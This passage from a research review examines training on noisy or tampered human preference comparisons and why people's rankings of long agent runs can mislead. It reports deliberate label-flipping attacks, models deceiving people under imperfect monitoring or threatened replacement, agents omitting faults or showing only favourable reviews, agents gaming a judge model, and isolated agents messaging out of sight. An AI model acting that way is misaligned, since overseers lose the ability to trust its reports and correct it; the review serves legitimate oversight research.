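B's lead, which the learner needs to detect, shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*p*. If the plans are close, the random variation in the answers hardly changes, so the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2*p*)² times as many comparisons:

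| Reversal rate | Lead that remains | Comparisons needed to replace one without reversals |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 16% | 68% | 2.2 |
| 25% | 50% | 4 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 |
| 45% | 10% | 100 |

Agreement of 73 percent between annotators implies an error rate of at least 16 percent, which a developer can offset by roughly doubling the data. In practice, the increase could need to be much larger. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 20 to 40 percent of pairs in modern preference datasets may contain errors or contradictions. If these were all random reversals, a developer would need 3 to 25 times as many comparisons.

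Reversals also make gaps look smaller. At a temperature of 1, B should come first 73 percent of the time when the gap is 1. With 25 percent reversals, B comes first only 62 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.47 in the Bradley-Terry model. A gap of 3 looks like 0.98, and no gap can look larger than 1.1. The plans stay in the same order, but a reward model would greatly underestimate how bad the worst ones are.

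A developer who knows *p* can correct for this. If *L*(B ≻ A) is the usual training loss for the label "B over A", the corrected loss for that label is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,L(B\succ A)-p\,L(A\succ B)}{1-2p}$$

The corrected loss, averaged over the random reversals, equals the loss on the original label. In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues built the correction into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of ranked responses without a separate reward model. Their version, rDPO, removes the distortion but doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed. It also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong.

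Mistaken labels can harm real training more than the formula implies, because a large model can memorise them instead of averaging them out. Cao and colleagues also cite experiments in which adding 10 percentage points of label noise lowered a model's win rate by tens of points.

### More votes or more pairs?

If three independent annotators are each right 75 percent of the time, their majority is right 84 percent of the time. With five annotators, the figure is 90 percent. The table uses the formula above to show how much data would match 1,000 error-free comparisons:

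| Votes per pair | Majority is right | Pairs needed | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 84% | 2,100 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 90% | 1,600 | 8,000 |

If new pairs cost nothing, annotators' time is better spent voting once on each of many pairs than voting repeatedly on fewer pairs. But each new pair from a team of agents requires two complete runs, so collecting more votes on existing pairs may be cheaper overall.

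Collecting more votes per pair doesn't reduce a bias that annotators share. Suppose each annotator is wrong on 25 percent of pairs, including 10 percent of all pairs on which everyone picks a longer, worse plan. If their other errors are independent, the majority of three votes is right on 83 percent of pairs and the majority of five on 87 percent, but no number of votes can raise the figure above 90 percent.

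### Working out whom to trust

A majority vote gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. Doing better requires estimating each annotator's reliability, meaning how often they choose the better output. But the best evidence of which output is better is what reliable annotators choose. Expectation-maximisation therefore starts from a guess and alternately improves its estimates of annotator reliability and of which outputs are better.

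RE-PO does this during training and uses the model's own opinion as evidence. Suppose an annotator with reliability η chose plan B, and the model currently gives B a probability *q* of being truly better. The chance that the label is correct is

$$w=\frac{q\,\eta}{q\,\eta+(1-q)(1-\eta)}$$

Training then gives weight *w* to the annotator's choice and 1 − *w* to the opposite choice. The annotator's estimated reliability moves towards the average *w* of their labels.

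For example, suppose the model gives B a 20 percent chance of being better, but the annotator prefers B. If the annotator's reliability is 90 percent, *w* is 69 percent, so the label is still probably correct. If reliability is 60 percent, *w* falls to 27 percent, and training puts more weight on A than on B.

Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to DPO and three related methods, and trained two older models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The main tests used data built from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI feedback. These data didn't identify annotators, so the method treated all the labels as coming from one. They measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers with reference answers. RE-PO raised the win rate in all eight combinations of model and method, by 1.3 to 7.0 points, but in two of them a simpler method that assumes a fixed chance of error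 did better. rDPO, which corrects for random reversals, scored slightly below ordinary DPO with Mistral and 3.5 points below it with Llama.

The more relevant test used MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 identified human annotators:

| Model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

A second judge model also favoured RE-PO. But the largest gain in the main tests depended heavily on the initial value set for the annotator's reliability. With Mistral and DPO, RE-PO gained 7.0 points when the researchers set this value to 90 percent, but only 2.4 to 2.9 points at 55, 75 or 99 percent. They compared these settings on the same benchmark, so part of the 7.0 points may come from choosing a value that happened to score well there.

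Cao and colleagues also checked the reliability estimates by adding random errors to copies of a dataset at known rates. The estimates closely followed those rates, even with one careful and one careless annotator. They treated GPT-4o's labels as correct and added only random errors, so the test shows that RE-PO can detect carelessness, but not whether it can detect bias.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduces RGPO, which estimates reliability before training. It compares annotators with one another instead of with the model, so it needs several votes on each pair. For each annotator, it estimates a confusion matrix, a table of how often they answer "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible true preference. This can show, for example, that an annotator tends to answer "tie" even when the true preference is "A" or "B".

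Suppose two annotators who are each right 60 percent of the time choose plan A, and one who is right 95 percent of the time chooses plan B. If the plans were equally likely to be better beforehand and ties are excluded, plan B is better with probability 89 percent, even though most of the annotators chose plan A.

RGPO then drops pairs it classifies as ties and gives less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. With a scaling coefficient of 1, a 3–2 vote among equally reliable annotators still counts 58 percent as much as a unanimous vote.

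Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2, another set of human judgments. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, again scored by a judge model:

| Model and dataset | Before training on preferences | DPO | DPO with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | 30.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 30.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref | 49.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
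| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 49.1% | 44.3% | 46.4% |

With two other training methods included, RGPO raised this win rate in all 12 combinations, and eight of the gains were statistically significant. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, it helped in ten of the 12, four of them significantly. But training Qwen on HelpSteer2 lowered its AlpacaEval 2 performance with all three methods, even when RGPO was used, so removing noise doesn't guarantee that the remaining preferences are worth training on.

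HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of votes as a separate person. RGPO's gains on that dataset may therefore come mainly from removing disputed pairs. RGPO classified 32 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs and 29 percent of MultiPref pairs as ties, while ordinary averaging classified 12 percent of each dataset that way. Huang and colleagues also tried dropping the pairs on which MultiPref's annotators had been least confident. With Llama and DPO, this filtering gave about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard but only a fifth on AlpacaEval 2, so RGPO seems to add something beyond filtering.

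It would be useful to know whether people also prefer the answers from models trained with RE-PO and RGPO. Judge models agree with one another more than people do, so a method that overrules unusual human labels could score well with a judge model without serving the people who gave those labels.

### When the minority is right, or just different

Both methods assume that each pair has one true preference, so anyone who often disagrees with the estimate of that preference gets a low reliability score, whatever the reason. Low scores can also result from having little data on a person. Huang and colleagues found that the lowest scores on MultiPref mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs.

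Suppose 70 percent of travellers want cheap plans and 30 percent want comfort, and all of them answer consistently. In half of the pairs of plans they compare, one plan is both cheaper and more comfortable, so everyone agrees. In the other half, the two groups disagree. The comfort-seekers will therefore agree with a model that has learned the majority's taste only half the time, the same rate as if they had answered at random.

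Suppose the groups disagree on a pair. The model gives the cheap plan a 70 percent chance of being better, and RE-PO estimates that the majority is 90 percent reliable and the minority 50 percent. A minority vote for the comfortable plan then counts as 30 percent of a vote for that plan and 70 percent of a vote for the cheap one. If training fits these weights exactly, the cheap plan's probability rises from 70 to 88 percent, then to 95 percent after another round. Ordinary training would have left it at 70 percent.

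The result would be the same if the minority preferred comfortable plans because they had read reviews reporting bedbugs in the cheap hotels. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RE-PO could treat the wrong labels as reliable if the starting model were badly misaligned, though they saw no sign of this with models already trained to follow instructions. A few questions with known answers would help distinguish careless annotators from those who disagree, because a careful annotator who prefers comfort would still answer them correctly. If the disagreement is legitimate, a lottery or a partial ranking is the better remedy, because neither treats one group's wishes as errors.

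### What if someone tampers with the comparisons?

An attacker who chooses which labels to reverse can do more damage than the same number of random errors. Suppose 10,000 comparisons of travel plans include 100 between a short plan and a long one, and only these 100 show whether the traveller prefers short or long plans. If 1 percent of all labels are reversed at random, about one of the 100 will be wrong. An attacker who can change the same number of labels could reverse all 100.

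In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) study this worst case for several agents. Their data consist of pairs of complete runs, with a separate preference for each agent. The attacker sees the whole dataset and can change up to a fraction ε of it in any way, including the runs themselves.

Their defence relies on trimmed estimation. After filtering out extreme runs, the algorithm repeats these steps for each agent:

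1. Start with a guess at the agent's rewards.
2. Set aside the share ε of comparisons that fit the guess worst.
3. Fit new rewards to the rest, and return to step 2 until the fit stops improving.

The algorithm then chooses the strategies with the smallest estimated Nash gap (the sum of what each agent could gain by switching strategy alone), allowing for the remaining uncertainty about rewards. Trimming limits the influence of implausible labels, but it can distort honest data. If 88 of 100 honest comparisons favour B and 12 favour A, setting aside five of the 12 raises the estimated reward gap between the plans from 2 to 2.5.

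With *n* agents and *m* comparisons, and leaving out several other factors, the bounds on the Nash gap are:

| What the data cover | Bound | If ε falls from 4% to 1%, the first term falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature that affects rewards or how runs unfold | *n*ε + *n*/√*m* (nearly) | About a quarter |
| An equilibrium and departures by one agent at a time | *n*√ε + *n*/√*m* | Half |

The second term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as developers collect more data. The first term doesn't, because an attacker who controls 1 percent of the data still controls 1 percent of a larger dataset. Narrower coverage makes the first term larger, since √ε is ten times as large as ε at 1 percent corruption. Nika and colleagues say that full coverage is rarely possible in practice, so the weaker bound, for unilateral coverage, is more realistic. They leave open whether a better algorithm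 could improve that bound.

Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of agents, partly because the Nash gap is defined as the sum of the agents' gains. The bound on the average gain per agent stays about the same as the team grows, but the theorem doesn't rule out one agent having most of the total.

The omitted factors can be very large. In the bound for full coverage, one of them grows exponentially with the number of steps in a run and is at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for ten steps. At 1 percent corruption, the bound is then much larger than anything the agents could gain, unless the theorem's unspecified constants are very small. The theory therefore shows how damage grows with corruption, but it doesn't give a safe level of corruption for a real system.

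The algorithms for finding a Nash equilibrium also take too much computation to be practical. Nika and colleagues provide a faster algorithm that finds a coarse correlated equilibrium instead, with a similar bound. Their work is theoretical, and they leave experiments to future work. Applying the results to language models would be difficult because the proofs assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features. The results also require a separate preference for each agent, as does the theory of Zhang and colleagues.

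### Filtering comparisons with several verifiers

A simpler defence is to remove suspicious comparisons before training. *Fault-Tolerant Preference Alignment via Multi-Agent Verification* proposes MPV, in which *n* separate agents check each item for factuality, safety, ethics and trustworthiness. An item enters the training data only if at least *k* of them approve it.

Suppose 25 percent of comparisons are wrong. Each of four verifiers approves 80 percent of the correct ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones, and their errors are independent. The last column uses the formula for random reversals to estimate how many error-free comparisons the remaining data are worth:

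| Approvals required | Kept from 1,000 comparisons | Wrong among those kept | Equivalent error-free comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 25% | 250 |
| 2 of 4 | 817 | 11% | 510 |
| 3 of 4 | 635 | 3.3% | 550 |
| 4 of 4 | 309 | 0.7% | 300 |

Requiring three of the four approvals works best here. Requiring all four removes nearly every wrong comparison, but it also removes so many correct ones that the filtered data are little more useful than the unfiltered data. The MPV paper describes the same trade-off and proves that consensus can suppress corrupted data exponentially under mild assumptions.

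As with PGED, the benefit shrinks if the verifiers make the same mistakes. The verifiers also can't detect every kind of error. A factuality agent could reject a plan with an invented hotel award, but it couldn't determine whether the traveller really preferred plan B.

Training Qwen2-7B, a small 2024 model, using MPV with DPO made it less likely to refuse harmless requests and better able to cope with noisy training data. With stricter thresholds, it covered fewer facts, and its confidence estimates were less accurate on some datasets.

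### Correcting the examples instead

Before training on comparisons, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. If these contain errors, the model learns the errors too. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, therefore use unreliable comparisons to correct the demonstrations:

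1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the other half.
3. Ask an annotator to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration if the annotator prefers the new answer. In most experiments, this can change up to 15 percent of the dataset per round, starting with the most confident verdicts.
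5. Train a new model on the corrected dataset, and repeat.

In most of the experiments, a small language model stood in for the unreliable annotator and also wrote the original demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K when a model with 2 billion parameters supervised one with 7 billion. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and cDPO assumes that each label has a fixed chance of being wrong:

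| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| IPO | 36.0 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| cDPO | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| rDPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

The differences in the first round are small enough to be due to chance, but by the third round, label refinement is almost 4 points ahead of DPO. The correction for random reversals again does no better than ordinary DPO. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because a small model's mistakes are systematic rather than random.

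DPO's difficulty seems to come from the penalty for moving too far from the starting model. When the comparisons were perfect, DPO improved the model and worked best with a weak penalty. When they were unreliable, a weak penalty let the model learn the annotator's mistakes, while a strong one kept it from correcting what it had learned from bad demonstrations. After one round, DPO reached 36 percent accuracy using only the most confident 15 percent of the verdicts, compared with 32 percent using all of them.

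Two further tests help explain why label refinement works. Replacing demonstrations without any comparisons made the model worse on every task, so even unreliable verdicts were useful. Training DPO on pairs generated similarly to those in label refinement left accuracy at 33 to 35 percent after four rounds. Label refinement's advantage therefore seems to come from correcting the demonstrations rather than choosing better pairs.

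Label refinement also beat DPO on database queries, safe instruction-following and mathematics with a larger model. In a test with people, online workers spent one to two minutes writing an answer to each of 1,000 instructions, then about 30 seconds on each comparison. They weren't allowed to look anything up. Llama 3 70B improved more over two rounds with label refinement than with DPO.

DPO works well without label refinement when demonstrations and comparisons are reliable. Refinement also can't remove a shared bias, and each round could spread it to another 15 percent of the demonstrations. Ye and colleagues trained only single models. In a multi-agent system, each demonstration would be a complete run, and replacing it could discard one agent's good work along with another's mistake.

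## In which tasks are reliable rankings least to be expected?

The online workers who compared answers for Ye and colleagues spent about 30 seconds on each pair. Comparing two complete runs by a team of agents can take hours, and even a patient principal may rank them badly in some tasks. A ranking is harder to trust when there is no answer to check, the work is too long to read, the agents know more than the principal, the principal can't see every step, or the consequences appear only later.

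In most studies of these problems, people judge one run at a time. No study seems to have had people rank several long runs by a team of agents, so the evidence about rankings is mostly indirect.

### When there is no answer to check

When a task has no correct answer, people rank by their own criteria, which adds noise. This may be why agreement about which arguments were persuasive was barely above chance in *STATe-of-Thoughts*.

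A person's criteria can also change during the task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed twelve employees of a large technology company using a web-browsing agent. Some wanted extra dishes after seeing the menu. One had asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site but decided that five out of six were probably enough.

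Rankings could become inconsistent when people change criteria between comparisons, as happened when the traveller judged each pair of plans on a different feature. But the study didn't collect rankings, and there seems to be no direct evidence of cycles in people's judgments of long runs.

### When the work is too long to read

Failed runs by the search agents in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens. At 0.75 words per token and 240 words a minute, one run would take a person more than three hours to read. The researchers considered this too slow, so they had a model mark suspicious passages first for people to check. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Claude did all the annotation and rated its own confidence as high for only about 40 percent of the runs.

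Even shorter runs take a while to review. In *Counsel* (2026), people took about 20 minutes to check the errors that judge models had flagged in a customer-service run, and about 30 minutes for a data-analysis run. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run of a multi-agent industrial workflow. At that speed, reading five runs to rank them would take about 50 minutes.

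A principal with a rubric, a list of requirements to mark as pass or fail, can probably rank a successful run above a failed one, but the ranking is likely to be noisier when both runs succeeded and differ in how the agents worked. With a rubric, people agree well on whether a long run succeeded. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports 89 to 99 percent agreement (kappa 0.77 to 0.88) on whether computer-use agents had completed their tasks. People agree less on what went wrong along the way. When three annotators looked for errors at each step in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), kappa was 0.54, and two annotators in *LongRCA Bench* (2026) blamed the same step for a failure 40 percent of the time.

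Annotators can agree and still be wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 runs marked as successful by human annotators and judged eight to be failures. In one, the agent had to find a product whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for labels on coding runs, but both annotators started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may explain part of their agreement.

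Long runs can also bias people towards accepting the result. In a controlled study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve other employees to judge an agent's answers, half of them wrong, in about five minutes each. The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers but rejected only 2 of 24 correct ones.

The researchers also tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 percent. Participants again accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers, and their average confidence in those verdicts rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

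In an earlier test of other displays, people often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. Such leniency would affect a ranking only if people applied it unequally, as they would if they preferred runs that look reasonable, because some wrong runs look more reasonable than others.

### When the agents know more than the principal

The clearest evidence on expertise comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect that the visible checks did not catch. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39 percent.

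To see what this could mean for rankings, suppose a principal compares a correct program with one that has a hidden defect. If the principal finds the defect, the correct program comes first. If not, the principal either picks at random or picks the program that looks better:

| Programming skill | Defects found and fixed | Correct program first, if misses lead to a random choice | Correct program first, if the faulty one looks better |
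|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 17% | 58% | 17% |
| Intermediate | 39% | 70% | 39% |
| Advanced | 57% | 79% | 57% |

Beginners who choose at random between a correct program and a faulty one add only noise to the rankings. But if the faulty program looks better to them, their errors are biased, and a vote among many beginners would almost always choose it.

These figures are rough. Participants saw one program at a time, and some may have noticed a defect without fixing it. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and detection ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks. It also varied the people's skill rather than the agent's, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent knows more than any available expert.

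Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the cases where they missed it. Giving more weight to confident verdicts, which looked promising after debates, would therefore probably help little here. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The longer time probably includes fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reading catches more defects.

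### When the principal can't see every step

According to Rauba and colleagues, a principal usually knows less than the agents because each agent has its own instructions, tools and documents and doesn't automatically share what it learns. To know as much as the agents, the principal would have to process every document, tool call and reasoning step, which could take a person longer than doing the task.

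A judge model reads faster than a person, but the combined record may not fit into its context window (the amount of text it can process at once), and models tend to miss information in long texts. Even a complete record wouldn't reliably show why an agent acted as it did, because its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. Researchers also can't reliably infer an agent's intentions from its internal calculations.

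The paper argues that this gap becomes dangerous when the agents' goals conflict with the principal's. If an agent also knows when someone is watching, deception can be a rational response to imperfect monitoring. The paper takes its proposed remedies from economics, where, for example, a used-car seller can offer a warranty to show that the car is sound, and an employer can audit work that looks unusual.

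Rauba and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and some parts of their argument are better supported than others. Agents have separate information because of how developers build these systems. The reading times above support the claim that observing everything is demanding, at least for people.

Evidence for conflicting goals is less direct. It comes from tests in which models withheld information or deceived people, including simulations where the model faced replacement. These tests show that models can behave this way, but they don't measure how often agents hide things from a principal who ranks their work. There also seems to be no experiment that varies how much of a team's internal messages principals see and measures how their rankings change.

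The gap can make a ranking unreliable even when no goals conflict. Dissanayake and colleagues planted the defects, so the agent had no plan to deceive anyone, but most of the defects still went undetected. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) notes that many agents write a summary at the end of a task. If the traveller reads only the summary, a hotel booking that the agent never confirmed may look the same as a confirmed one.

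Random omissions add noise to rankings. When rank is used as a reward, omissions can become a bias, because an agent that admits a fault may rank below one that leaves it out. Final outputs can also leave out a great deal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in July 2026, and a ranking of their final outputs would have revealed none of them.

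### When the consequences appear later

A principal who ranks work when it is delivered can judge only what is visible by then. If a quick repair and a careful one both work on the first day, the quick one may rank higher because it arrived sooner or looks simpler. Such rankings would favour work that fails later. No study seems to compare rankings of agents' work made at delivery with rankings made once the consequences are known, so the size of this bias is unknown.

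Learning about outcomes may improve later judgments. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had worked. Participants then caught 51 percent of hidden defects, up from 28 percent. Every participant received this feedback, so practice may explain some or all of the increase.

Another drawback of waiting for outcomes is that only the chosen plan has one. After the holiday, the traveller knows how plan B turned out but not how plans A and C would have gone. The traveller can then judge plan B better, but can't rank all three plans by outcome.

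### Mathematics with known answers

Mathematics with known answers avoids most of these problems. A program can compare the final answer with the correct one, even if the solution is long and the principal knows little about the subject. Results on JudgeBench suggest that the best judge models are also very accurate here.

A solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still passes a check of its final answer. Kenton and colleagues found that if a judge model replaces this check, training can also teach agents to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepts.

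All the test problems for ALIGN and most of the evidence for CCPO and C3 come from mathematics. Much of what researchers know about training teams of models therefore comes from a setting where human rankings are least needed, and it may not carry over to tasks where nobody can check the answer.

### Long software projects

Tests make software easier to judge than most work, but they cover only what someone thought to test. The tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were single functions that took minutes to write. A real project can have thousands of interacting parts, and some faults appear only when many people use it or when another developer tries to change it. But developers know their own projects better than the participants knew these tasks, so their detection rate could be higher or lower than the participants' rate.

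Reviewers also have limited time. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out to double their output using AI. In April 2026, AI wrote about 90 percent of pull requests (proposed code changes). There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Because the number of pull requests also grew, roughly nine times as many had no human review.

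The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments each month, but silent approvals roughly doubled. Most of the extra work was either reviewed automatically or approved without comment. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly describes developers working out their own rules of thumb for supervising coding agents.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes, and follow-up fixes didn't become more common. But these measures miss many defects and any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain. The study covers one company with generous AI budgets, and its reviewers approved changes instead of ranking them. Ranking would add to their workload because they would have to read at least two versions of each change.

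For software, a ranking is most useful after tests have removed the versions that fail. Hiding some tests from the agents would make it harder for them to pass by meeting only the visible requirements. A company could also have people closely examine a random sample of the remaining changes to better estimate how many faults the quick reviews miss.

### Open-ended research

Open-ended research includes deciding what would count as a good answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on two questions from unpublished papers. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use per question, plus computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results.

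Both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they drew broad conclusions from small or hand-picked datasets. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways in a run on one of the questions.

The experts had spent months on the same questions, so they could find faults that an ordinary reviewer might miss. They also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Their judgments of two poor papers can't show how reliably experts would rank two good ones.

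Evidence from conferences suggests that reviewers would often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees accepting that many at random would disagree on about 38 percent of decisions, so the real committees' kappa was only about 0.33.

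One reason may be that reviewers notice different things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers in Nature-family journals, reports that only 3.4 percent of the points overlapped between two human reviewers, compared with about 21 percent between two AI reviewers. A second human reviewer may therefore add more new information than a second AI reviewer. Two people can each find a different real fault, so the low overlap doesn't mean that human reviewers contradict each other.

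In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the same problems as the experts, but they listed serious faults alongside minor ones. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. An outside AI reviewer did recommend it for early drafts, and the agents mentioned this in their final reports. If agents can choose which reviews to show, the principal will get a biased picture even if each reviewer's errors are random. Both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the stricter reviewers recognise good research or reject everything.

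Polished writing could add another bias. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers used to treat clear, thorough writing as a sign of careful work, but AI now makes such writing easy to produce. He proposes that reviewers largely ignore the writing. He doesn't measure the effect, and the two agent-written papers don't fit his argument well because both experts found them hard to read. The concern would apply more strongly to agents that write better.

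### Planning and negotiating for people with conflicting interests

Some disagreements remain even if everyone knows all the facts and ranks without mistakes. Suppose two agents negotiate the sale of a bicycle that is worth €100 to the buyer and €40 to the seller. They could agree on €60 or €80, or make no deal. The buyer ranks these outcomes €60, €80, no deal, and the seller ranks them €80, €60, no deal. The rankings show that either price is better than no deal, but not which price is fairer. With three or more people, the combined rankings can also form a cycle, as they did for the three friends.

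People may also be unable to tell whether their agent negotiated well. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a one-week market, described in *Project Deal*, in which Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 of its employees. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, people represented by stronger models got better prices, and those with weaker agents didn't notice that they were losing out.

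A likely reason is that people saw the deal they got but not the one a stronger agent would have made. A ranking of agents by customer satisfaction could fail to reflect a real difference in performance. This is one experiment, which a company ran with its own models and employees. Participants traded ordinary goods with a budget of $100 each, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge agents negotiating salaries or long contracts.

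Customers could compare their deal with prices for similar goods. Developers could also have several agents negotiate the same simulated sale, in which the developers know what the item is worth to each side. In both cases, someone still has to decide how much each person's gain should count.

Planning for a group combines these problems with delayed consequences. The friends can check the budget and opening hours before they leave, but they won't know whether the hotel is noisy until they get to Lisbon. A rubric can rule out plans that break fixed requirements, such as a maximum price, but it can't determine whether a day at the coast is worth more than a better hotel.

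### When a ranking is still the best signal

For matters of taste, such as the style of a hotel room or the wording of a birthday message, the system's goal is to satisfy the principal's preference. That preference can't be checked against an outside answer, and an agent's greater expertise doesn't make it wrong. The outputs are also often short enough to compare in full. In these cases, a ranking by the person who will use the result is the most direct evidence available.

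Such a ranking is still noisy, because people don't always make the same choice twice. But a judge model would probably be less reliable than the person, since the judge in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted people's choices less accurately than their own earlier choices did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also expect people to keep reviewing results as models improve, because what people consider correct is partly subjective and changes as they see more of the work.

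Many tasks combine taste with checkable facts. An agent could check the flight connections, prices and room availability in each plan for a trip to Lisbon, and the traveller could then rank only the plans that pass. This would make the traveller less likely to reward an attractive plan that wouldn't work.

| Setting | Main failure | Strength of evidence | Check that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
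| Mathematics with known answers | A judge model rewards convincing wrong solutions (bias) | Strong, from experiments with known answers | Automatic comparison with the correct answer |
| Long software projects | Reviewers miss faults that pass visible tests (noise, or bias if the faulty version looks better) | Moderate: a controlled study of short tasks and review records from one company | Hidden tests, rubrics, close review of a random sample, and records of later faults |
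| Open-ended research | Reviewers disagree and notice different faults (noise) | Moderate for papers by people; weak for papers by agents | Several expert reviewers and attempts to repeat the results |
| Planning or negotiation with conflicting interests | Accurate rankings conflict, and people can't see the deal they missed | Strong in theory for conflicting rankings; weak for missed deals, with one company experiment | Rubrics for fixed requirements, comparable prices, and a follow-up once the outcome is known |
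| Matters of taste | The same person chooses differently next time (noise) | Moderate, from small studies of repeated choices | Asking the same person again |
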